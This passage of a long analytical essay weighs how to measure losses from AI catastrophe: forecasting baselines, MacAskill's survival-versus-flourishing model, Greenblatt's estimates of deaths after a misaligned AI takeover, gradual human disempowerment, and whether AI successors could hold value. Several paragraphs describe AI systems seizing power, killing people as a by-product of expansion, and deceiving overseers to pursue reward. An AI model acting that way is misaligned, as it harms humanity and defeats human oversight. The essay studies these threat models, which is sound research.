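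Near the threshold α, a small change of opinion can have a large effect on the probability of existential catastrophe. If the forecaster lowered the value of lock-in from 0.3 to 0.297, the loss from lock-in would rise to 60.1 percent, and with α at 60 percent the probability of existential catastrophe would jump from 20 to 30 percent. The expected loss against the future without catastrophe would rise only from 25.5 to 25.53 percent. Changing the baseline can have just as large an effect. Even the ordinary future loses 90 percent when measured against the best feasible future, so an existential catastrophe is certain with α at 50 percent.

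Greaves thinks it is good that α is somewhat vague, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. That vagueness is acceptable in a definition, but a forecaster who publishes a probability has to choose a value for α, and readers need to know what it is.

### The pessimist's case

A pessimist might agree with the first forecaster about what each outcome is worth but put the chance of extinction at 60 percent, takeover at 20 percent, lock-in at 10 percent and an ordinary future at 10 percent. The expected value of the future would then be only 0.15.

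Takeover with survivors is worth 0.1, so for the pessimist it loses only 33 percent of the present expectation. Lock-in is worth 0.3, twice the expectation, so it counts as a gain. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's terms, a permanent dictatorship would arguably be an existential eucatastrophe. With α at 50 percent, the pessimist reports a 60 percent chance of existential catastrophe, all of it from extinction. If the pessimist counted the same outcomes as the first forecaster, the figure would be 90 percent.

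These results are odd, but they aren't simply mistakes. If the pessimist could guarantee a lock-in, they should do so by their own numbers, because 0.3 is better than 0.15. People go wrong when they read the scores as measures of how bad the outcomes are. The two forecasters agree on how bad lock-in is, yet one scores it as a loss of 59.7 percent and the other as a gain of 100 percent.

Someone whose beliefs moved gradually from the first forecaster's to the pessimist's would likewise report that takeover had become much less bad, when it had only become more likely. This is because the present expectation includes more of a catastrophe's damage as the catastrophe becomes more probable. The extreme case is Greaves's example of a lock-in that everybody already knows about, which shows no loss at all.

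Both forecasters estimate that takeover would lose 90 percent of the value of the future without catastrophe, and that lock-in would lose 70 percent. Their total expected losses are 25.5 and 85 percent, which differ only because the forecasters disagree about how likely takeover and lock-in are.

### MacAskill's surviving-and-flourishing model

MacAskill's baseline is the best feasible future. In his model, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a future of near-zero value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a future, as a share of the value of the best feasible one.

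His illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F. Eliminating every catastrophe would add a 20 percent chance of a future 10 percent as good as the best feasible one, a gain of 2 percent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 points in the 80 percent of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72 percent, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating all risk of catastrophe.

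The two gains add up to 74 points, but the expected future falls 92 points short of the best one. Humanity could get the other 18 points only by solving both problems. The value of preventing catastrophes therefore depends on F. It is 2 points while surviving futures stay mediocre, but would be 20 points if they were all as good as possible. So people who expect work on flourishing to succeed have more reason to care about survival.

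The factor of 36 also depends heavily on the inputs. The general formula is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S). Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's essay, also published a technical companion, the *Supplement* (2025). The *Supplement* gives a factor of only 1.9 if S is 65 percent and F is 50 percent, 361 if S is 95 percent and F is 5 percent, and 9,801 if they are 99 percent and 1 percent. It settles on a factor of about 100.

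### Does takeover count as survival?

If "survival" meant avoiding a future worth exactly nothing, nearly all current work on AI takeover would count as work on flourishing in the model, because the world after a takeover would still have some value on many moral views. Forethought therefore counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100 percent. The value of the best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over the future's value.

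This cutoff is so low that many takeovers would still count as survival. In the worked example, a takeover with survivors is worth 0.1 out of 10, or 1 percent of the best feasible future, which is ten times the cutoff. Only extinction counts as near zero, so S is 95 percent and F is 7.8 percent, which makes the problem of flourishing 223 times as large as the problem of survival. If the forecaster instead treated extinction, takeover and lock-in as worthless, S would be 70 percent, F would be 10 percent, and the problem of flourishing would be 21 times as large.

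MacAskill's informal description counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so it is closer to that second calculation. It suits people who think a world run by the AI systems in question would be worth almost nothing. People who expect such a world to keep a few percent of the best feasible value need to say whether they count it as survival, since that choice can change the factor tenfold.

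Forethought thinks there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. AI systems that spread worthless structures through space could then displace a civilisation that would have used the resources well. Such a takeover would have a large negative value, not a value near zero, so the definition, read literally, would count it as survival. Forethought says its argument isn't meant to depend on reclassifying takeover in this way. It suggests setting zero at the value of a takeover by unconscious AI systems that spread and pursue a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. If extinction is a 100 percent loss, a takeover like that would be a loss of more than 100 percent.

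### Objections to the model

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, the 2025 forum post in which MacAskill announced his essays, thinks that he is far too optimistic about survival. In the commenter's experience, people become more pessimistic about advanced AI the longer they work on the problem, and a risk below 10 percent isn't tenable for anyone who has looked at it in detail. (The commenter grants that people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to enter the field.)

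MacAskill replies that his example assumes a risk of 20 percent, but that the argument holds at any risk below 90 percent if F is 10 percent or less. Under the formula, flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. He admits that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. At a 70 percent risk, the factor falls from 36 to about 4. If all three catastrophes are worthless, the pessimist described earlier is exactly at the break-even point, with a 10 percent chance of a future that is 10 percent as good as the best.

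The commenter largely accepts this reply but doubts that the two factors are separate. The commenter thinks we will probably get a near-best future if people work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals we want, and that we will all die if they don't. F would then be close to 100 percent, and survival would be the larger problem. Another participant doubts that "near-optimal" means the same thing to everybody and expects conflict over whose values the systems should follow. A large part of this disagreement is about why moral views differ on how hard the best future is to reach.

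Another objection is that people may not be able to do much about flourishing. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. A company can pay for research on making its AI systems safe without anyone else's agreement, but rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other planets would need laws and perhaps treaties. The *Supplement* guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel. But within those ranges, work on flourishing could be 100 times less tractable and only 10 times more neglected, which would remove most of the factor of 36.

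The model also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, raising S would do harm. In a 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that the essays leave out futures with negative value to keep the argument focused. He says that he and MacAskill don't think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

### Which worlds would be saved?

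Multiplying S by F may overstate the benefit of preventing catastrophes, because worlds that need saving are often badly run in other ways. Forethought imagines that our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, F is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9 percent of that of the best feasible future.

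In this example, "the future without catastrophe" can also mean two things. A forecaster can condition on there being no catastrophe, which means looking only at the worlds that avoid one by themselves. Those worlds are mostly well run, and their average value is 12 percent of the best feasible future. The expected future has a value of 9.62 percent, so the expected loss from catastrophe is 20 percent of the baseline. Alternatively, the forecaster can use imaging to estimate what would happen if something prevented every catastrophe. The baseline then includes the badly run worlds that would otherwise have had one, so its value drops to 10 percent, and the expected loss is only 3.8 percent of it. The second calculation is the right one for estimating what prevention would achieve.

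Forethought also considers a reason why the worlds that people save might instead be better than average. If a given amount of computing power can do far more than people now think, AI will become dangerous sooner, but a future that escapes the danger could also produce more value. Forethought finds this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, but calls the matter debatable.

### Measuring what an action changes

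Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, measures from what would happen if a person wasted the time or money under their control. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With b for the baseline action and x for the action under consideration, the change in expected value is

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

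The first term is the action's "existential impact", and the second is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But the government would also lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable. If K is initially 1, the government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so creating it causes a net loss of 0.04. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe matters, so creating the government would still be the right choice.

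Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless, an assumption that Forethought calls "Dichotomy". The choice between the last two columns of the table would then matter much less, because a future without catastrophe would usually be close to the best feasible one. MacAskill and Assadi reject the assumption, partly because groups with different values may divide the resources of space. Some might use their share very well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes. They also point out that averaging an all-or-nothing forecast with a more gradual one produces one that is not all-or-nothing, though they acknowledge that this can fail if the best outcomes are much better on the all-or-nothing view than on the gradual one.

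*Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short version of the paper, proposes that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is far below the 50 or 90 percent in Greaves's definition. The *Supplement*'s cutoff for a near-zero future is also 0.1 percent, but of the value of the best feasible future, which makes it about 13 times as large as the grand-challenge threshold in the worked example.

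### Choosing a baseline

The present expectation is the right baseline for deciding whether to accept one outcome to escape the risk of others, because the expectation is what a person would give up. For judging a particular project, a more useful baseline is the future that would follow if nobody carried it out. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates the two ways the project could help or harm.

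The future without catastrophe is the best of the three baselines in the table for adding up the danger from AI or comparing two people's estimates of it. The losses measured against it don't automatically add up to zero, and the score for takeover doesn't change when a forecaster becomes more pessimistic. But forecasters have to agree on a list of catastrophes and on how good the future would be without them.

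The best feasible future is a suitable baseline for MacAskill's question of whether to put more effort into preventing catastrophes or into improving the futures that avoid them, but a poor one for reporting AI risk. Against this baseline, the first forecaster's total expected loss is 92.55 percent and the pessimist's is 98.5 percent, which makes their views look similar even though the pessimist thinks a catastrophe is three times as likely. The totals also depend on a guess about the value of a future nobody has seen. If the best feasible future were worth 100 instead of 10, the first forecaster's total would rise to 99.3 percent, and catastrophes would account for only a quarter of a percentage point of it.

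### What a fraction leaves out

A future that falls 99 percent short of the best feasible value could still be wonderful. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that the scale makes such futures sound barren. A world with far more joy, freedom and discovery than people have ever known might have only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value.

Fractions also don't show how much the whole future is worth. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines a simple model from Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Extinction is the only kind of catastrophe in the model, and no value comes after it. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so adding up all the centuries gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r.

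If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v. Extinction loses 100 percent of the future's value in both cases, but the amount lost is about 250 times as large in the second.

Measuring gains as a fraction of the future's expected value can make equally valuable projects look very unequal. Halving the risk for one century from 20 to 10 percent raises the expected value of the future by 12.5 percent, while halving it from 2 to 1 percent raises it by only about 1 percent. But the future is worth 4v in the first case and 49v in the second, where v is the value of one century, so both projects gain 0.5v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the initial risk. Thorstad concludes that lowering the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting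 several people out of poverty.

The differences are larger if later centuries are better than earlier ones. If a century's value is proportional to how many centuries away it is, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r². That is 20v at a risk of 20 percent and 999,000v at 0.1 percent.

Two people who agree about the risk this century can still disagree about the stakes. Many people who think the current risk is high expect it to fall sharply if humanity gets through a "time of perils". If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, the future is worth 800v in the simple model. If it stays at 20 percent, the future is worth 4v. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports expecting such a fall, though he thinks that people who believe the current risk is high need something like it to show that reducing the risk has astronomical value. MacAskill's model can't help settle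 this disagreement, because its derivation divides out the chance of surviving later centuries.

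## How much is lost if humans survive but AI systems hold power?

The forecaster in the worked example gave AI takeover with survivors a value of 0.1, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a future without catastrophe is worth 1. A number like this has two parts. If humans end up with a share h of all the resources that civilisation can reach, including other stars and galaxies, then

retained value = h × (quality of human use) + (1 − h) × (quality of AI use)

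Quality here means value per unit of resources, relative to a future without catastrophe. The quality of the AI systems' resource use depends on their goals and whether they are conscious. Setting that quality to zero for now isolates the value of human survival.

Suppose humans get one millionth of the resources and use them as well as they would have used all of them. If value is proportional to resources, the future loses 99.9999 percent of its value, almost as much as if no humans had survived. If a takeover were certain, ensuring that humans survived it would do about as much good as a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it.

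If civilisation can reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a millionth of the stars would still give humans 100 trillion. Someone who thinks that extra resources matter less and less will therefore see a much smaller loss than someone who values every star equally. If each tenfold increase in the number of stars adds the same amount of value, humans get 14 of the 20 tenfold increases between one star and all of them, so the loss is at most 30 percent.

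Other people care most that humans go on living well on Earth, which takes hardly any resources. If they give this half the weight and the use of all reachable resources the other half, a future in which humans live comfortably under AI rule loses about 50 percent of its potential value.

If humans are certain to live well on a millionth of the resources, neither the proportional view nor the half-weight view gives the forecaster's 0.1. Someone who holds the proportional view could reach 0.1 by expecting humans to get a tenth of the resources, or by including the 10 percent chance, mentioned earlier, that the AI systems are kind. Otherwise, the value has to come from what the AI systems do with their own share.

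These differences help explain why people misunderstand each other about "doom". According to the forum post *Levels of Doom*, people tend to take "disempowerment" to mean either extinction or a fairly good future, and many already feel both powerless and fine. The post distinguishes disempowerment from extinction and from "eutopia", where humans can enhance themselves with no fixed limit on how much they can come to matter. It also points out that many arguments that AI will cause extinction, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, still apply if AI systems care just enough to keep people alive. Showing that people would survive doesn't answer those arguments for someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction.

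### How many people would die in a takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

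AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power. They might also have goals that involve killing people, or changing them so much that it amounts to killing them. But the largest part of Greenblatt's extinction estimate, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion. AI systems might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and everyone would die as a by-product unless the systems had some reason to prevent it.

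Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach. Keeping people only as "uploads", digital versions of their minds, might use about a trillionth. Even a very weak motive could therefore be enough for the AI systems to spare people.

Greenblatt suggests two reasons AI systems might have a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people for their own sake, or somebody else might offer them something in return for keeping people alive. That offer could come from aliens they meet later, or through "acausal trade", in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough,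 because the AI systems are in a hurry, are racing one another, or never get round to such a minor task. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

One commenter on the notes puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter thinks developers who could give AI systems the right kind of concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too.

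Another commenter thinks Greenblatt is too quick to infer that an AI system that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI system might likewise prefer a living Earth to a dead one, but prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much could be done with that billionth. He adds that people often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But human behaviour is weak evidence about AI systems, whose motives come from a very different process.

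Greenblatt expects the future to be "much less good" even if humans survive an AI takeover, because AI systems would use the resources of space for much worse things. He also says that, on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 percent or 90 percent. The table tests this claim, assuming that any survivors live well on a millionth of the resources and that the AI systems' use of the rest is worthless.

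| Chance of extinction after a takeover | Loss if value is proportional to resources | Loss if living well on Earth has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.99991% | 55% |
| 25% | 99.999925% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 99.99999% | 95% |

His claim holds in the middle column, where the disagreement about extinction hardly affects the loss. In the last column, that disagreement changes the loss by 40 percentage points. Someone who gives that much weight to life on Earth has good reason to care whether AI systems would spare people, and to value work that makes a takeover less deadly without preventing it.

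### Losing power without a takeover

Humans could also lose power without anybody seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. Workers in the United States have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and what they buy shapes what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

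If AI systems come to do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human decision-makers will lose out to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Citizens who have lost their wages may turn to the government for an income, which gives it power over them just when it needs them less. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

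Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of human disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people may stay rich in absolute terms, through investments or state benefits, while nearly all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. They call this "an enormous loss of human potential", even if living standards never fell. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy and companies stop making what people need. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction.

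The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar distinction in April 2024, in a comment on a forum post about Leonard Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He complained that the paper's notion of disempowerment covered two very different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1 percent of world income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, AI systems keep humans in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thinks the first world is acceptable and more or less what AI will bring by default, while the second is much worse and less likely. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction. He thinks both worlds matter but agrees that they differ ethically.

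Suppose humans in the comfortable world control 1 percent of resources, and life in the oppressive world is no better than not existing. If value is proportional to resources, the comfortable world loses 99 percent and the oppressive one loses 100 percent. If half of the value instead depends on people living well on Earth and the other half on resources, the losses are 49.5 and 100 percent. Most of the disagreement between Barnett and Kulveit's group about relative disempowerment could therefore remain even if they agreed on how people would live.

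Barnett returned to the argument in a reply to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He compares humans to the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution although individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off. He says peaceful trade could make both humans and AI systems richer, and that AI systems may also have interests that deserve consideration. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asks what humans could sell if machines were better at almost everything. Barnett answers that they could live off land, businesses and investments, as retired people do now.

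Turner then asks whether AI systems would eventually own all the capital, since they would presumably invest better. The human share could shrink to almost nothing even as people grew much richer. Suppose humans and AI systems start with equal amounts of capital and reinvest everything, with humans earning 5 percent a year and AI systems earning 10 percent. After 100 years, the human share is just under 1 percent, but human wealth has grown more than 130-fold. If value is proportional to resources, nearly all of it has been lost. Someone who cares mainly about life on Earth may see no loss, as long as people can keep their property and land and food stay affordable.

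It is harder to say whether they could keep it. Barnett points out that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society, yet the law protects us. Turner doubts that laws would bind superintelligent AI systems, and asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats. The work of Kulveit and colleagues suggests that states respect citizens' rights partly because they need citizens' cooperation, a need that AI systems would remove.

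### Is self-government valuable in itself?

People with a high standard of living may still have lost something by no longer being in charge. Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. "Domination" means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. "Incapacitation" means people can no longer build good lives for themselves. "Disenfranchisement" means humans have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation, so even rule by a single human dictator would not be complete disenfranchisement. In Barnett's comfortable world, humans may suffer disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each kind would be.

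The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that domination is bad even when the rulers are kind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, under which people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests, even if the interference never happens. Sparrow compares humans under a benevolent superintelligence to pets that roam the house freely, but only as long as their owner allows it.

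Sparrow thinks people would not be free under a superintelligence even if it consulted them and carried out their wishes. Citizens of a democracy can challenge their government's decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but people would have no such check on a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not be enough, because it would still be able to. He thinks freedom would require an AI system that was unable to act against human interests, and doubts that anybody could build one.

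This argument is a reason to count self-government separately from living standards, but it doesn't settle how much weight self-government should get. Suppose someone gives 50 percent of the weight to the use of all reachable resources, 30 percent to living well on Earth and 20 percent to self-government. If humans live comfortably under AI rule with a millionth of the resources, 70 percent of the value is lost, compared with 50 percent if self-government has no weight of its own. Someone who thinks life without freedom is worth little would put the loss close to 100 percent.

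Many people already have almost no influence over how the world is run, yet don't think their lives are worth a fifth less because of it. They may value humans governing themselves collectively, or they may not value self-government for its own sake. Self-government would still have practical value, because people without power can't defend what they have. If living well on Earth accounts for half of the future's value, and there is an even chance that the AI systems will soon stop protecting people and let them die, the expected value retained drops from 50 to 25 percent.

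Keeping humans in charge could also have downsides. Matthew Adelstein, who writes under the name Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once these are aligned and well tested. He wants systems whose values change as they think about moral philosophy. On a Forethought podcast, he said that locking in current human values would be a cosmic catastrophe. Sparrow's objection would apply to such systems however good their decisions were, so the disagreement is partly about whether better decisions can make up for the loss of freedom.

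As a compromise, people could let AI systems make decisions but keep the right to take that power back. The forum post *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage his kingdom. The king's word is still law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, you would need to study the Vizier's mind. By Sparrow's standard, the king's authority protects his freedom only if he could actually overrule the Vizier. A right to take power back from AI systems would likewise be worth little if people couldn't enforce it.

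## What is a world run by AI successors worth?

On some views a takeover looks almost as bad as extinction, partly because the calculations so far have counted everything AI systems do with their own resources as worthless. People who reject that assumption can assign a takeover the same probability as others do and still report a much smaller loss.

The forecaster in the worked example gives extinction a 5 percent chance, takeover with survivors 15 percent and lock-in 10 percent. Suppose AI systems cause the extinction and run the world afterwards, and the survivors of a takeover get too small a share of resources to matter. The table shows the expected loss in percentage points, where a future without catastrophe is worth 1.

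| Value of an AI-run world | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover | Loss from lock-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −7.5 | 7 | −3 |

Someone who accepts the bottom row should think that AI catastrophes, taken together, make the future slightly better.

Barnett points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that an asteroid that killed all humans would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humans would probably build their own. A forecaster who thinks an AI civilisation would be worth something needs to estimate the value lost separately for the two kinds of extinction.

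### The case for almost nothing

Many different things make human lives go well, and successors might miss some of them. Suppose a good life needs ten ingredients, such as friendship, knowledge and variety, and its value comes from multiplying them together. A civilisation that achieves 90 percent of every ingredient then keeps only 35 percent of the value, and one that leaves out a single ingredient keeps nothing. If the ingredients simply added up, both civilisations would keep 90 percent. So if the ingredients multiply, AI systems could lose all the value without being malicious, for example by having no interest in variety and filling the galaxy with copies of one contented moment.

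Careful moral thinkers can disagree almost as much about which futures are valuable. Bentham's Bulldog compares totalism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, with critical-level theories, on which an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. A critical-level theorist's ideal world might have about 1 percent of the possible value by totalist standards, while critical-level theories might rank the totalist's ideal world below an empty one. Philosophers defend both theories, so AI successors could hold values that some philosophers share and still lose nearly everything by the standards of others.

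Successors may also feel nothing, like Bostrom's unconscious machines, and consciousness alone wouldn't add much value. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* argues that a single AI system that gained control of everything and pursued some irrelevant goal would turn almost all its resources into dead matter, even if the system itself were conscious. The result could also be worse than nothing, because an AI system that doesn't care about suffering would have no reason to avoid building worker machines that feel pain if pain were an efficient way to direct them.

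Most of the pessimist's case also applies to humans. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if humans stay in charge and proceed without a clear plan, the future will achieve less than 1 percent of the value of an optimal one. If he is right, an AI-run world could achieve only about 1 percent of that value and still be as good as a human-run one. To show that AI succession would lose almost all the value of a human-run future, the pessimist has to argue that AI systems would achieve only a small fraction of what humans would.

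### Children or corporations?

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a future in which AI systems built by humans spread through the universe and achieve their goals. He thought the outcome could be good if the systems were aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want, or if they were unaligned but did things with the stars and galaxies that people would be glad of anyway. He guessed that the second possibility recovers about 25 percent of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI. He was very unsure, and thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

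The 25 percent is an average over the AI systems that people might build. Every system might be worth 25 percent as much as an aligned one, or one in four might be worth as much as an aligned one and the rest nothing. The difference matters to anyone who could choose which system to build, because in the second case a good choice would avoid the entire loss.

Christiano set a much higher bar for calling an AI system a "good successor". He would have to prefer giving it control of the world over a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

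Some people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AI systems to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. People who think of children imagine successors making some strange kind of art across the universe, but they could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximising whatever its version of profit had become. He uses the corporate comparison mainly to weaken the appeal of the first, and doesn't claim that either is accurate.

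He also separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI system's welfare matters, and whether we should be happy for it to get what it wants. A conscious system could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler, just as a person can. He worries that companies will learn to build systems that are very good at attracting sympathy, so that anyone who doubts that a PepsiCo-like system should inherit the universe will look like a moral monster. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *Emotional Alignment*, propose a design policy that would help with this. If no AI system has significant moral status, meaning none matters morally for its own sake, companies shouldn't design any to provoke emotional reactions that only beings with moral status deserve.

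Christiano nevertheless thinks some unaligned systems would be good successors. He starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm aliens in another star system for much the same reasons he would hesitate to harm people in another country, and a civilisation of AI systems might be in a similar position to those aliens.

He imagines a way to build AI that he admits is crazy. People simulate a planet like Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and hand it control of the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, each would give up its own world and gain another's, and all of them would avoid a 10 percent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting another world while keeping their own, so the simulators would first test whether the simulated civilisation would hand over control if their positions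 were reversed. Commenters on his post doubted that anyone could predict alien behaviour well enough to run the test. Even if the plan is impractical, it can still show that a mind can be unaligned, in the sense that it isn't trying to do what we want, and still be a good successor. One commenter replied that such a civilisation would be a good successor only because its values resembled ours, which is a kind of alignment. That seems right, but it doesn't show how close the resemblance has to be.

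### Similar numbers, different meanings

In an online exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt estimated that an AI takeover would preserve 10 to 30 percent of the value the future would have under human control. He would be happier handing the universe to aliens, which he thought would preserve 50 to 90 percent of that value, and fairly happy handing it to dogs made as intelligent as people.

Greenblatt rates AI systems below aliens because a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to give the systems good values. He imagines systems that spend the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text. Developers then select the ones that get the best results, and end up with systems that trick their overseers and ruthlessly pursue reward. Aliens evolved much as we did, and he is more willing to trade places with them.

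Barnett called this ranking bizarre, because AI systems learn from human writing and their developers will at least try to align them, whereas nothing pushes aliens towards human values. He added that evolution rewards deception too. If people were asked what they would do as dictator of the world, their answers would often differ from what they would actually do.

Greenblatt suggested that the two of them might have only minor quantitative disagreements, and asked Barnett for numbers. Barnett gave these, while warning that he hadn't thought about them much:

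| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

Barnett's 15 percent falls inside Greenblatt's range, but it covers unaligned AI in general, whether or not it seizes power. Greenblatt's figure is for AI systems that seize power in a coup or revolution, an event he thought about 25 percent likely.

They also use different baselines. Greenblatt compares a takeover with human control, while Barnett compares all four outcomes with aligned AI built tomorrow. Compared instead with aligned AI built at the same time, Barnett's unaligned AI keeps 15 percent of the value if built tomorrow and 50 percent if built in a century.

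Their reasons differ even more. Greenblatt mostly cares about how the resources of the far future will be used. Barnett says that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people alive now, their communities and values, and the existence of beings who live good lives. Much of what he values about the present will be gone in 100 years whatever happens, so he halves the value of aligned AI that arrives late. Most of the 85 points he subtracts for unaligned AI tomorrow therefore seem to reflect what present people would miss out on. The subtraction doesn't imply that he thinks AI civilisations are worth little, and elsewhere he argues that they may be worth as much as ours.

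These differences would lead to opposite decisions about delay. Suppose that waiting 100 years would guarantee aligned AI. On Barnett's numbers, waiting is worth 50, and building now is worth 100 if the AI is aligned and 15 if it isn't, so waiting is better only if the chance of alignment now is below about 41 percent. For someone who thinks a takeover keeps 20 percent of the future's value and a century's delay loses only 1 percent, waiting is better unless that chance is above 98.75 percent. Greenblatt's view is closer to the second. He thinks people who care mainly about the far future would want to keep pausing until another year of delay cut the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

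Asking people for a percentage doesn't reveal these differences. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* defines a "Strong Utopia" as a future that realises at least 95 percent of its potential value. When a reader asked what "value" meant, another reader advised them to use their own conception. Two people who followed that advice could both answer 20 percent and disagree almost entirely about what is valuable.

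### As much as a human future, or more

Greaves thinks humans are special among the species on Earth because of their capacity for well-being and their intelligence. If another kind of being had both and replaced humans, in her view that would not necessarily be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds in a footnote that even if AI systems felt nothing and humanity died out, this would not necessarily be a catastrophe if the systems went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

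Convergence Analysis quotes Ord, who says he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can work out what would be best. A civilisation of machines that made paperclips and never asked whether they should would not meet this standard, though it might meet Greaves's if the machines were intelligent and happy enough.

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should replace themselves with artificial beings once they can create ones with much better lives. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, irrational desires and decaying bodies.

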